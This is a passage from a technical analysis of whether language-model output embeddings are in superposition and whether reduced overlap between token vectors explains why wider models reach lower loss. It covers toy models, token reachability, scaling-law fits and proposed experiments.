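Liu and colleagues used weight decay to switch between weak and strong superposition. In most runs, they used 1,000 features, widths from 10 to 100, and an average of one active feature per example. They tried ten settings of the decay strength γ, from −1 to 1.

With positive γ, every row shrinks a little at each step, and a row stays long only if it reduces the error enough. The rows therefore split into two groups, with lengths near 0 and near 1. At suitable settings, about m rows stay long, mostly those of the most frequent features. This is called weak superposition. With negative γ, a different rule brings every row close to length 1, which is called strong superposition. To tell the two apart, Liu and colleagues measure the fraction of rows longer than 1/2, which is about m/n in weak superposition and nearly 1 in strong superposition.

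The rule for negative γ partly guarantees this result, because it requires rows of length 1 whether or not they help. The model itself determines the rows' directions and their small departures from length 1. Rows for frequent features are slightly longer than 1, and rows for rare features are slightly shorter. About m²/2 rows are longer than 1, or all of them if m²/2 exceeds n. The number m²/2 is close to m(m + 1)/2, the most vectors that an equiangular tight frame can have. The longer rows also resemble such a frame in that their mean squared overlap is about 1/m and their squared overlaps usually vary less than those of random vectors. When all features are about equally frequent, this variance can be close to zero.

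This prediction can be checked against GPT-2 small, where m²/2 is 294,912, far more than the 50,257 tokens. All its output vectors should therefore be nearly equiangular, with overlaps close to 0.036 or −0.036. Luisto measured overlaps with a mean of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.054. By the rough estimate given earlier, the mean squared overlap should still be about four times the random value after subtracting the average row. Uneven token frequencies are unlikely to explain this excess. In the toy model, the variance exceeded the random value only when frequencies fell off steeply with rank, and Liu and colleagues found that token frequencies fall off more gently, roughly as 1/rank.

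Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) show in *Emergent Phases of Superposition* that short rows do not rule out superposition either. They gave the toy model 10,000 equally frequent features, with about 50 active at a time, and varied the width. In narrow models, some rows still had almost no length, while above a critical width every row had an appreciable length. But even the narrow models always represented more features than they had dimensions, so they were in superposition although they left some features out.

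When E features are active on average, the critical width grows in proportion to E log(n/E). That expression is about 265 in this example, but it leaves out a constant factor. The formula also assumes that many features are active at once, so it does not apply directly to next-token prediction, where exactly one token comes next.

### The inference to real models

The argument for language models has four steps:

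1. Treat each token as a feature and the output matrix as the toy model's W.
2. In OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, even the shortest output vector has a non-zero length, so every token is represented.
3. The vocabulary size n is far larger than the width m.
4. The tokens must therefore share dimensions, which is strong superposition.

Steps 2 and 3 guarantee overlap, which satisfies the interference condition in the definition of superposition. An untrained matrix can satisfy this condition too. If its entries have a standard deviation of 0.02, a common choice, then at width 768 every row has a length of 0.55, give or take about 3%, so none is near zero.

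The toy model can drop a feature by shrinking that feature's row. Training a language model is less likely to shrink the vector of an unused token, because it pushes the vector away from the hidden states, which can make it longer. GPT-2 Medium, which belongs to one of the four families, has 49 tokens that Land and Bartolo could not get it to repeat, yet all 49 meet the row-length criterion for being represented.

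A deeper problem with using lengths is that subtracting the same vector from every row of W changes the lengths but never the predictions. For example, subtracting one token's output vector from every row turns that token's row into zero. The same shift can change the toy model's error, because the ReLU treats each output separately and the error depends on each output's actual value.

In a softmax model, the closest equivalent of a dropped feature is a pair of tokens with identical output embedding rows. Without biases, the model gives both tokens equal probability in every context, however much their real frequencies differ. The differences between rows, not their lengths, therefore show which tokens a model fails to distinguish.

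### What it means to recover a token

The definition of superposition also requires a decoder that can recover each feature from h. For tokens, it is not obvious what the decoder should recover.

The target for R² cannot be the next token itself, because the context often doesn't determine which token comes next. Suppose "Paris" comes next in 1% of contexts, and an ideal predictor gives it a probability of 50% in 2% of contexts and 0% in all others. Even this predictor has an R² of only 0.49 for whether "Paris" comes next. With a tolerance of 0.05, this token would count as lost.

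The logits can't be used to judge whether the vectors are in superposition either. The model defines its logits as the product Wh, so Wh gives them exactly for any matrix W, even a random one.

The natural target is each token's true probability in the given context. We could require only that each token can be the top choice in some context, that the top few tokens have the right probabilities, or that the entire distribution is right. The rank limit of the softmax can make the last standard impossible to meet, so the weaker standards are the interesting ones.

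### Can every token be the top choice?

Token i has the highest logit if some h satisfies

(wᵢ − wⱼ) · h > 0 for every other token j

Such an h exists exactly when wᵢ lies outside the convex hull of the other output vectors. If wᵢ is outside, a flat boundary separates it from the hull, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary is a suitable h. If wᵢ is inside, it is a weighted average of other vectors, wᵢ = Σcⱼwⱼ, where the weights cⱼ are not negative and add up to 1. Without biases, this gives

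log pᵢ = Σ cⱼ log pⱼ

so the token's probability is always a weighted geometric mean of other tokens' probabilities. It can tie with the highest of them but never exceed it.

For example, if we add a fourth token with the vector (0, 0) to the three vectors at 120 degrees, its logit is always 0. The other three logits always add up to 0, so at least one of them is 0 or more. The fourth token's probability is highest when h = 0, where all four tokens get 25%, so the model cannot give it more than 25% even in a context where that token is certain to come next.

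If all output vectors have the same length L and no two are identical, every token can have the highest logit. Setting h = wᵢ gives token i a logit of L². Any other token j gets L² times the cosine similarity between wᵢ and wⱼ, which is less than L². Normalisation does not change this, because the ranking depends only on the direction of h.

When the vectors have unequal lengths, setting h = wᵢ may not give token i the highest logit. Another token j gets a higher logit if the length of wⱼ times the overlap exceeds the length of wᵢ. At an overlap of 0.27, the average in GPT-2 small, wⱼ would have to be more than 3.7 times as long as wᵢ, but at an overlap of 0.8, just over 1.25 times as long would be enough. The risk is therefore greatest for short vectors that point in a similar direction to long ones, though a different h may still give their tokens the highest logit.

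In *Stolen Probability*, Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved the result about interior vectors and looked for words with such vectors in two kinds of small recurrent model. AWD-LSTM has an ordinary softmax, and MoS averages several softmaxes. For the 500 interior words with the highest peak probabilities, they compared each word's peak probability in the training text with its peak under a trigram model, which predicts each word from counts of which words followed the previous two.

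| Model | Width | Words classified as interior | Average peak probability | The same for trigrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | 50 | 6,155 | 0.004% | 20.7% |
| AWD-LSTM | 100 | 5,205 | 0.018% | 15.6% |
| AWD-LSTM | 200 | 2,064 | 0.113% | 12.5% |
| MoS | 50 | 4,631 | 0.4% | 16.8% |
| MoS | 100 | 4,371 | 8.6% | 22.6% |
| MoS | 200 | 2,009 | 40.0% | 30.9% |

The counts are unreliable. An exact search was too slow, so Demeter and colleagues used an approximate one and set it to classify at least 1,000 words as interior. This search would have classified words as interior even in a model that had no interior words. Apart from a small effect of biases, the probability of a truly interior word can never exceed 50%, so an average of 40% in the widest MoS model suggests that many of those words were misclassified. The low probabilities at width 50 are more convincing, and they fit the expectation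 that the problem fades as width grows.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed an exact test of whether any hidden state h gives token i the highest logit. The test starts with h = wᵢ. If another token j has the highest logit, the test reflects h across the plane where i and j tie, and checks again. If token i still doesn't have the highest logit after 2,500 reflections, a linear programme either finds an h for which it does or proves that none exists. The linear programme also handles biases.

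A search of seven language models, including GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, found no token that could never be the top choice. The search needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average, so the token's own output vector nearly always worked as the hidden state. Of 143 translation models, 13 had unreachable tokens. All 13 came from one collection of models with width 512. Nearly all the unreachable tokens were single characters or encoding artefacts, and only two were recognisable pieces of words.

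A later check gave the same result for language models. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023), a study of models that look up similar contexts in a database, reports running the same code on two more transformers without finding an unreachable token.

Every token in these language models is therefore recoverable in the weakest sense. But Grivas and colleagues also tested random matrices, and with 10,000 rows they expected no unreachable tokens once the width exceeded about 30. Modern models have widths in the thousands, so an untrained output matrix would pass the test too.

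### Several likely tokens at once

A stricter test is whether the model can assign the right probabilities to several of the most likely tokens. Basri and Jacobs prove that even a randomly initialised output matrix can do this for a rather large number of tokens, and their experiments on random and trained matrices support the result. They also derive an upper limit on how many probabilities any trained matrix can specify. The vectors can therefore pass this test too without a learned arrangement, provided the rest of the network can produce the right h.

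*Neural networks learn bloom filters*, a LessWrong post, describes one way a network could produce it. A small network learned to spread probability evenly over a given set of tokens. It assigns each token a subset of its hidden coordinates as a code, then combines the codes of all tokens in the set. A token gets the highest logit if the combination covers its whole code. Occasionally the combination also covers the code of a token outside the set, and the network wrongly treats that token as a member.

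These errors are rare but large, so a small average error can hide them. Unusually, overlap among the chosen tokens' codes reduces the chance of admitting an unchosen token, because the codes cover fewer coordinates together. According to the post, there is no evidence that large language models work this way.

### Reachable tokens that a model fails to produce

Training may fail to find a suitable h even when one exists. Godey and Artzi showed this with SpamLang, an artificial language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. A transformer can in principle predict it almost perfectly with any vocabulary size, even at a width of two. They trained models of width 576 on 41 million tokens with vocabularies from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. Learning became harder as the vocabulary grew, and with the largest vocabularies no learning rate they tried worked properly. One model with 16,384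 symbols continued a run of A's correctly, but one with 131,072 produced mostly other symbols.

Godey and Artzi attribute the difficulty to the output matrix compressing the gradient. However, they kept the amount of text fixed, so each symbol occurred about 40,000 times with the smallest vocabulary and only about 300 times with the largest. Those occurrences also came in runs, because each sequence contains only one symbol. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from having fewer examples of each symbol.

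A model can also lose the ability to produce a token. Users of the M2 models from the Chinese company MiniMax noticed that the models could not output the name of the singer Ma Jiaqi, although they could answer questions about him. The tokenizer treats "Jiaqi" as one token. The base model produced it correctly, but fewer than five examples in the conversational fine-tuning data contained it.

MiniMax compared the input and output embedding matrices before and after fine-tuning. The input vectors had hardly changed, but the output vector for "Jiaqi" was among those that had changed most. Its nearest neighbours were mostly other personal names before fine-tuning, but afterwards they included many markers for calling software tools. Of the output vectors for the 200,064 tokens in the vocabulary, 9,805 had a cosine similarity below 0.95 with their earlier versions.

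To fix this, MiniMax added about 500 artificial conversations in which the model had to repeat lists covering the whole vocabulary. Every output vector then kept a cosine above 0.97 with its earlier version, and the model passed 13 of 16 tests with rare tokens, compared with 4 of 16 without the extra data. This improvement does not prove that the moved output vectors caused the failures, because the extra data also trained the rest of the network to produce rare tokens. The model without the extra data also answered correctly when directly asked to introduce Ma Jiaqi, so "Jiaqi" could probably still be the top choice for some hidden states. The network did not reach those states in other contexts.

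Recoverability in practice therefore depends on the hidden states a model produces, which cannot be determined from the output matrix alone. One could test recoverability with artificial text whose true probabilities are known, like the text Kar used to compare optimisers. If crowding matters, the model should make larger errors on tokens with large overlaps than on equally frequent tokens with small overlaps.

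### Do tokens stand for features?

Even if every token is recoverable, whether the vectors are in superposition depends on which features are being considered. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a language model predicts the next token in a document, whereas the toy model reconstructs its input. A feature inside the network, such as "is written in French", can affect thousands of tokens without having its own output vector.

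Whether the vectors are in superposition can depend on what we count as a feature. A model of width 16 could have as its output vectors all 65,536 lists of 16 entries that are each 1 or −1, enough for GPT-2's vocabulary. Every vector has length 4, n is about 4,000 times m, and the mean squared overlap is almost exactly 1/16. Any token is the top choice when h equals its output vector. If tokens are the features, every step of the argument for strong superposition holds. But if each coordinate stands for one property, such as whether the token starts with a capital letter, and we count those properties as the features, the model has 16 features at right angles in 16 dimensions and no superposition.

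Liu and colleagues call their link between tokens and features naive when discussing how long wider models might keep improving, and say the vocabulary size may be only a lower bound on the number of independent things in language. This is plausible if each token needs some information of its own and the network also represents ideas no single token expresses. For instance, the names of two unrelated people are hard to build from a few shared properties. But the 16-dimensional example shows that a model can distinguish n tokens with far fewer than n features, and tokens such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats" are not independent. The vocabulary size is therefore a lower bound on the number of outputs to distinguish, but not necessarily on the number of features.

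Real models are less extreme than this example. Kulkarni and colleagues measured effective ranks as high as 88% of the width, so the output vectors varied along most of the available dimensions, which a handful of properties could not produce. However, a matrix with m columns has a rank of at most m, so its rank can indicate that a model uses close to m independent directions but can never show that the model represents more than m features.

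Shi and colleagues say that showing a representation has more features than dimensions requires separate tests of geometry and recovery. By that standard, overlaps and row lengths are evidence about geometry only. Their survey also proposes two measures of recovery. The packing degree is the number of features recovered per dimension, for a stated decoder, error tolerance and distribution of feature values. The superposition benefit compares the quality of recovery with that of the best representation of the same width whose directions are all at right angles.

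A language model almost certainly benefits from representing more tokens than it has dimensions. If GPT-2 small gave 768 tokens a direction each and represented no others, it could not tell the remaining 49,489 apart. Its packing degree is 65 tokens per dimension if a token counts as recovered when it is the top choice for some h. This supports calling the tokens superposed, but it doesn't show that training contributed, since a random matrix of the same shape would have the same packing degree.

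The output matrix cannot supply a list of the features inside the network, so evidence that those features are in superposition has to come from elsewhere. Guo and colleagues point to dictionary-learning methods, such as sparse autoencoders, which have extracted millions of directions from the hidden layers of language models. That is far more than the number of dimensions, but a method that searches for many directions will return many, whether or not the model uses them. Shi and colleagues grade such findings on a scale that runs from the presence of a feature in the hidden state to an explanation of what the network does with it. The stronger claims require changing a feature and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour. Establishing superposition inside a model would require more than m features to pass such tests.

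## Testing whether overlap explains the gain from width

Liu, Liu and Gore argue that wider language models have lower loss partly because extra width reduces interference between tokens. They support this with a toy model, a fit to the losses of real models, and a calculation that links overlap to loss.

### How the toy loss falls with width

The loss of the toy model depends on width differently under weak and strong superposition.

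Under weak superposition, the model represents roughly the m most frequent features and drops the rest. A dropped feature costs its variance, which for a rare feature is about 4/3 of its frequency pᵢ. The loss is therefore

loss ≈ (4/3) × (sum of pᵢ over the dropped features)

If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i^α with α above 1, and n is much larger than m, this sum is proportional to 1/m^(α − 1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%. The loss would be proportional to 1/m only if α were 2.

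Under strong superposition, the model represents nearly all features and the loss comes from overlaps. If only feature j is active, with value 1, the output for feature i receives wᵢ · wⱼ when it should be 0. The squared error is the squared overlap, which averages about 1/m. The model's biases cancel some of this interference, but Liu and colleagues expect the 1/m dependence to remain.

They trained toy models with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, using three distributions of feature frequency:

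| Frequency of feature i | Exponent of the loss under strong superposition |
|---|---|
| Exponential, proportional to exp(−i/400) | 1.01 ± 0.05 |
| Power law, proportional to 1/i^1.2 | 1.0 ± 0.1 |
| Linear, proportional to n − i | 0.89 ± 0.05 |

Under weak superposition, only the power-law frequencies gave a power-law loss.

The exponent rises above 1 when feature frequencies are very skewed. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the m²/2 most frequent features then interfere very little, so the remaining features dominate the loss. The summed frequency of the remaining features is proportional to 1/m^(2(α − 1)), which falls faster than 1/m once α exceeds 1.5. The measured exponents are close to the predicted 2(α − 1), though nobody has solved the toy model exactly in this regime.

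To see which case applies to language, Liu and colleagues counted tokens with four tokenizers on four datasets and found α close to 1 in every case. If tokens are the features, strong superposition predicts a loss proportional to 1/m. Weak superposition predicts a much slower decline. With GPT-2's vocabulary, doubling the width from 768 to 1,536 dimensions would lower the summed frequency of the dropped tokens by only 17%.

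This comparison favours strong superposition only if tokens are the right features to count. If a model's internal features had frequencies with α = 2, dropping the rare ones would also produce a 1/m law.

### The exponent in language models

Liu and colleagues measured the loss of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models on four text datasets and fitted

L = C/mᵃ + constant

All models share the same C and a, and each of the 16 combinations of model family and dataset has its own constant, so the fit has 18 parameters. It gives a = 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on width.

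The paper derives a second estimate from Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to study how loss depends on model size and data. Part of the Chinchilla loss falls as N^(−0.35 ± 0.02), where N is the number of parameters, and N grows as m^(2.52 ± 0.03), where m is the model's width. Multiplying the exponents gives a width exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. Both estimates of this exponent are about two standard errors below 1.

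### From overlap to cross-entropy

The toy model minimises squared error, whereas language models minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct token. To connect the two, Liu and colleagues consider a context where token i is certain to come next. They set the hidden state h equal to token i's output vector, scaled to length 1.

Suppose for simplicity that all output vectors have length s, and call the overlap between tokens i and j ρⱼ. Token i has the logit s and token j has sρⱼ, so the loss is

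loss = log(1 + Σ exp(sρⱼ − s))

where the sum runs over all tokens except i. If sρⱼ is small, exp(sρⱼ) is close to 1 + sρⱼ + s²ρⱼ²/2. If the whole sum is also small, log(1 + x) is close to x, which gives

loss ≈ (n − 1)e⁻ˢ + s e⁻ˢ Σρⱼ + (s²/2) e⁻ˢ Σρⱼ²

The first term does not depend on width. Liu and colleagues attribute the second to correlations in the data, because tokens that fit the same contexts have positive overlaps. That leaves the third term. If squared overlaps average 1/m, it is about

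width term ≈ n s² e⁻ˢ / (2m)

For the smallest GPT-2, with n = 50,257 and m = 768, the width term is about 0.03 nats if s = 12 and 0.002 nats if s = 15. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is the natural one.)

The formula gives a 1/m law only if s stays constant as the model gets wider. Liu and colleagues support this by showing that the average length of the output vectors hardly changes with model size. But s is the correct token's logit, which also depends on the length of h. RMS normalisation gives h a length of √m, not 1, before the learned gain is applied. If the output vectors had a constant length L with the gain included, s would be L√m and the width term would be nL² exp(−L√m)/2, which falls much faster than 1/m.

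The width term is also sensitive to s. Raising s from 12 to about 12.8 lowers it as much as doubling the width does, so a model could in principle reduce interference by lengthening its vectors. Liu and colleagues reply that uncertainty in language limits the length, because with very long vectors each hidden state would strongly favour a single token. This is plausible, but it does not show that the limit is the same at every width.

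The assumption of small overlaps holds reasonably well for random directions. At width 768 and s = 12, a typical value of sρⱼ is 0.43, and the three-term approximation to the exponential is accurate to about 1%. But Luisto's average overlap of 0.27 for the smallest GPT-2 gives sρⱼ = 3.2, where the exponential is about 25 and the approximation gives 9.5. The expansion therefore requires subtracting the average vector from the output vectors first.

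### Is the predicted effect large enough?

To find out how much loss depends on width in practice, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, fitted the formula

L = c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

where D is the number of training tokens, ℓ is the number of layers and L₀ is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset become. For Pythia, they used a measure of training time in place of D. They found c_m = 381 ± 8 for Chinchilla and 539 ± 52 for Pythia. The table compares c_m/m with the width term from the cross-entropy expansion, in nats.

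| Source of the width term | Width 768 | Width 1,024 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to Pythia | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Fit to Chinchilla | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Expansion, s = 12 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| Expansion, s = 15 | 0.0023 | 0.0017 | 0.0006 |

The Pythia figures for width 768 are extrapolations, because Liu and Gore left the two smallest models out of that fit.

The fitted width terms are at least 17 times as large as those the expansion gives for s = 12, and more than 200 times as large for s = 15. Choosing a smaller s doesn't close this gap. At s = 8 the formula would match Pythia's coefficient, but the correct token would have a probability of only 6% even if no output vectors overlapped. The approximation log(1 + x) ≈ x is also inaccurate at s = 8. With the exact logarithm and random overlaps, the width term at width 768 peaks at about 0.05 nats, near s = 9.5.

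Much of this gap comes from assuming that only one token can come next. Suppose instead that ten tokens are equally likely, their output vectors are at right angles to one another, and h points towards their average. The width term can then reach 0.28 nats at width 768, and it still falls roughly as 1/m. This case is also unrealistic, because tokens that fit the same context tend to have similar vectors.

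The mismatch in size therefore doesn't rule out interference as the cause. The expansion shows how a 1/m term could arise, but it doesn't predict how much wider models reduce the loss. To predict that, researchers would need to calculate the interference from real hidden states, including those in contexts with many plausible next tokens.

### A threshold for the 1/m law

Even the toy model follows the 1/m law only above the critical width that Guo and colleagues found, where it begins to represent every feature. The threshold arises because dropping a feature is sometimes cheaper than representing it. Let E be the average number of active features. When all features are equally frequent, a dropped feature costs about

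(4/3) E/n

at any width. In a model that represents every feature, the interference costs each one about

(2/3) (E²/(mn)) log(n/E)

This second formula assumes that E is much larger than 1 but much smaller than the width, and that the width is much smaller than n. Interference does less harm as the model gets wider, so representing every feature becomes worthwhile at a width of order E log(n/E).

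The loss depends only weakly on width below that threshold and falls roughly as 1/m above it. Unequal feature frequencies raise the threshold because the rarest features are the last to become worth representing, but they also lower the loss because frequent features get more of the space.

The theory assumes that the directions of the represented features are essentially random, yet it reproduces the losses of trained toy models well when the features are equally frequent. A model can therefore reach a 1/m loss without an unusually good arrangement of directions, though it must still learn suitable lengths and biases.

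It is hard to tell where language models lie relative to the threshold. If tokens are the features and one is active at a time, E log(n/E) is only about 11 for GPT-2's vocabulary, far below any realistic width. The formula is only a rough guide in this case, though. For internal features, nobody knows E or n. Up to a constant factor, the threshold would be about 920 for one million features with 100 active at a time, and about 9,200 for ten million with 1,000 active, which is roughly the width of OPT-66B.

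Guo and colleagues cite one piece of evidence from language models, a distillation experiment by Sarkar and Deka. Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger one. When students were narrower than a critical width that scales as E log(n/E), their loss stopped falling at a floor. Sarkar and Deka attributed this floor to dropped features.

### Separating width from depth

Wider models in these four families usually have more layers too, so the exponent of 0.91 doesn't describe width alone. A transformer with width m and ℓ layers has roughly 12m²ℓ parameters outside its embeddings. Liu and colleagues found that the number of parameters grew as about m^2.5, so depth must have grown roughly as the square root of width. They acknowledged that the fitted term probably combines losses from limited width and limited depth.

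Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, tried to separate the effects of width and depth on loss. Most open model families vary too little in shape for this, so they used about 200 losses reconstructed from the Chinchilla experiments. They found exponents of 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth. Liu and Gore analysed 235 Chinchilla losses in a similar way and found 0.87 ± 0.06 for width and 0.97 ± 0.20 for depth.

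The exponent for width therefore stays near 1 after accounting for depth. The two fits use largely the same data, so they aren't independent confirmations. Both also assume that the effects of limited width and limited depth add up.

The separate terms help with an older puzzle from Katta's *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (2024). Earlier experiments had found that the ratio of width to depth could change more than tenfold with little effect on performance, provided the number of parameters stayed the same. Katta compared a model with another that is twice as wide but has a quarter as many layers. The two have the same number of parameters, but the second has half as many neurons in total. If both perform equally well because they learned the same features, the second must pack twice as many features into each neuron, apparently without performing worse.

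In the formula that Liu and Gore fitted, more depth can make up for a smaller width. For a fixed number of parameters, c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ is smallest at one ratio of width to depth, which is about 64 for Chinchilla. At this best ratio, the width term is twice the depth term. The table shows the formula's predictions for a pair of models like Katta's, one with a ratio below the best value and one above it. Predictions are given as multiples of the sum of both terms at the best ratio.

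| Ratio of width to depth | Width term | Depth term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 1.11 |
| 64 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 181 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 1.14 |

The first and last models have nearly the same total loss, although the last model's width term is half the first's. So Katta's observation is compatible with the view that crowding does increase the loss.

In the same formula, the data, width and depth terms are in the ratio 3:2:1 when developers divide a fixed amount of computation optimally between model size and training data. Even if interference from overlap caused the whole width term, it would account for only a third of the loss that more data and larger models could remove.

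### Other causes of an exponent near 1

Averaging also produces an exponent near 1, so the exponent alone isn't enough to identify the cause. If many parts of a network do the same job with independent errors, the variance of their average is inversely proportional to the number of parts. Liu and colleagues mention a toy model by Song and colleagues in which loss falls as 1/m for this reason, but consider it less relevant to language models because it applies to networks with more capacity than the task needs.

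Averaging is the proposed explanation for the effect of depth. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues found that most layers in Pythia-410M change the hidden state by similarly small amounts, and that these changes shrink roughly as 1/ℓ in deeper Pythia models. They infer that the layers do similar work and partly cancel one another's errors. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) investigates why the layers behave so similarly. If averaging can produce an exponent near 1 for depth, then finding an exponent near 1 for width is not enough to show that interference explains the gain from width.

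A more common view is that power laws in loss come from power laws in data. On this view, models learn frequent features or skills first, so the exponent depends on how quickly frequency falls from common features or skills to rare ones. Liu and Gore instead argue that general mechanisms fix the exponents, with superposition explaining the one for width, and that details of the data and architecture change only the coefficients. They suggest that both views may be right at different stages of training. One theory based on language statistics predicts an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 for the amount of data. This fits early training, but the exponent later in training is near 1/3.

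Superposition may affect the speed of training as well as the final loss. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a toy model that compresses 1,024 features through a fixed random matrix. Midway through training, the loss fell roughly as one over the training time, whatever the feature frequencies. Without compression, the exponent depended on the frequencies. This supports the idea that superposition can make an exponent insensitive to data, but the result concerns training time rather than width, and the Pythia losses fall with an exponent of about 1/3 instead of 1.

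Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, looked for overlap in the behaviour of the whole network. Their measure, F, is based on how the outputs respond to small changes in each input coordinate. F is large when these responses are strong or when different coordinates affect the outputs in similar ways. They trained models with 152 shapes at 12 budgets, from 0.3 to 50 million parameters.

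At budgets of 10 million parameters or more, shapes with a lower F had a lower loss, with correlations of at least 0.95 within each budget. At 1 million and 1.6 million, the correlations were slightly negative. F predicted the validation loss of the best shapes less well than the parameter budget alone did. Sun and colleagues say that a causal claim would need an experiment that changes the response while keeping the architecture fixed, or changes the architecture at matched compute.

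F also doesn't isolate the output vectors, since it depends on every layer. The preferred depth grew with roughly the 0.46 power of the number of parameters, and width with roughly the 0.27 power. Liu and Gore's formula predicts an exponent of 1/3 for both, though it may not apply to such small models.

Measuring overlap alone provides little evidence about whether it causes the gain from width. Before training, mean squared overlap already follows 1/m, but loss does not improve with width. The untrained model gives every token nearly equal probability, so its loss is about log n at any width, or 10.8 nats for GPT-2's vocabulary. In trained models, raw overlap can even increase with width, as it does between the two smallest GPT-2 models, but the shared direction explains much of that increase, so it does not refute the overlap explanation.

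### Experiments that change the output matrix

Experiments can distinguish between these explanations better than curve fits can. Several have changed the output matrix while keeping the width and depth of the rest of the network fixed.

Godey and Artzi found that learning slowed when they limited the rank of the output matrix, and they attributed this to compressed gradients. But a lower rank also confines the output vectors to fewer dimensions, which raises the minimum possible overlap between them. The resulting interference could explain the slower learning, as could the smaller range of logits that a low-rank matrix can produce.

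*Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026) separated the gradient's effect from the others. One group of models computed ordinary logits and updated the output matrix as usual, but sent a lower-rank gradient to the earlier layers. Another group had a low-rank output matrix. The table shows how much each change raised the loss, averaged over five runs.

| Model width | Rank | Low-rank gradient only | Low-rank output matrix |
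|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.144 |
| 32 | 8 | 0.080 | 0.183 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| 96 | 48 | 0.059 | 0.180 |

At half rank, the restricted gradient alone accounts for less than half of the harm. The rest could come from interference, but it could equally come from the limited range of logits or from having fewer parameters. The models were also tiny. The larger one had 2.26 million parameters and trained on only 1.23 million tokens.

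Murugan also increased the number of output vectors without changing the text. A model of width 32 that predicts one byte at a time normally has 256 outputs. Expanding this to 4,096 by adding outputs that were never correct raised the loss only from 2.259 to 2.264. The width term in the cross-entropy expansion is proportional to n, so at a fixed s it would grow 16-fold. But a model can easily assign very low logits in every context to outputs that never occur, so this is weak evidence against interference between real tokens.

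Using Coupled Adam to remove much of the direction shared by the embedding vectors barely changed a large model's loss. But we would expect little benefit from this even if interference explains the gain from width.

### The experiment that would decide

A direct test would change the overlaps at a fixed width and depth and measure the loss. Researchers could run it as follows:

1. Train several copies of a model with the same architecture, tokenizer and training text.
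2. Add a penalty that steers the mean squared overlap towards a different target in each copy, such as 1/m, 2/m and 4/m. Compute it after subtracting the average output vector, so that the shared direction doesn't count.
3. Keep the lengths of the output vectors and the rank of the matrix the same in every copy.
4. Tune the learning rate separately for each target, repeat the training with several random seeds, and compare the loss on new text without the penalty.

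If the loss from limited width is proportional to mean squared overlap, raising its target from 1/m to 2/m should increase the loss as much as halving the width. With the Chinchilla coefficient, that increase would be about 0.37 nats at width 1,024. A much smaller increase would mean that overlap between output vectors explains little of the gain from width.

The result would also depend on which tokens overlap. Moving "cats" closer to "dogs" may do little harm, but moving it closer to "parliament" would probably do more. So one set of copies should have added overlap between tokens that fit similar contexts, and another set between tokens chosen at random. If the harm comes from interference, it should be greater for the random tokens. Restricting the backward gradient separately, as Murugan did, would help rule out slower learning as the cause.

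The reverse experiment would widen a model while keeping the overlaps the same size. For example, researchers could double the width from 1,024 to 2,048 but hold the mean squared overlap at 1/1,024. If overlap explains the gain from width, most of the gain should disappear. If the wider model still improves by the usual amount, the benefit probably comes from elsewhere in the network. Doubling the width also gives each layer about four times as many parameters and more room for internal features.

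Byte-level models allow a test that needs less compute. They have only about 256 output vectors, so from a width of about 256 upwards each vector can be orthogonal to the others. Liu and colleagues predict that if tokens are the features, the loss from limited width vanishes once the width reaches the vocabulary size. Researchers could widen such a model from 256 to 512 dimensions at a fixed depth. Any large improvement would have to come from something other than reduced overlap among the output vectors, possibly from less interference between internal features.
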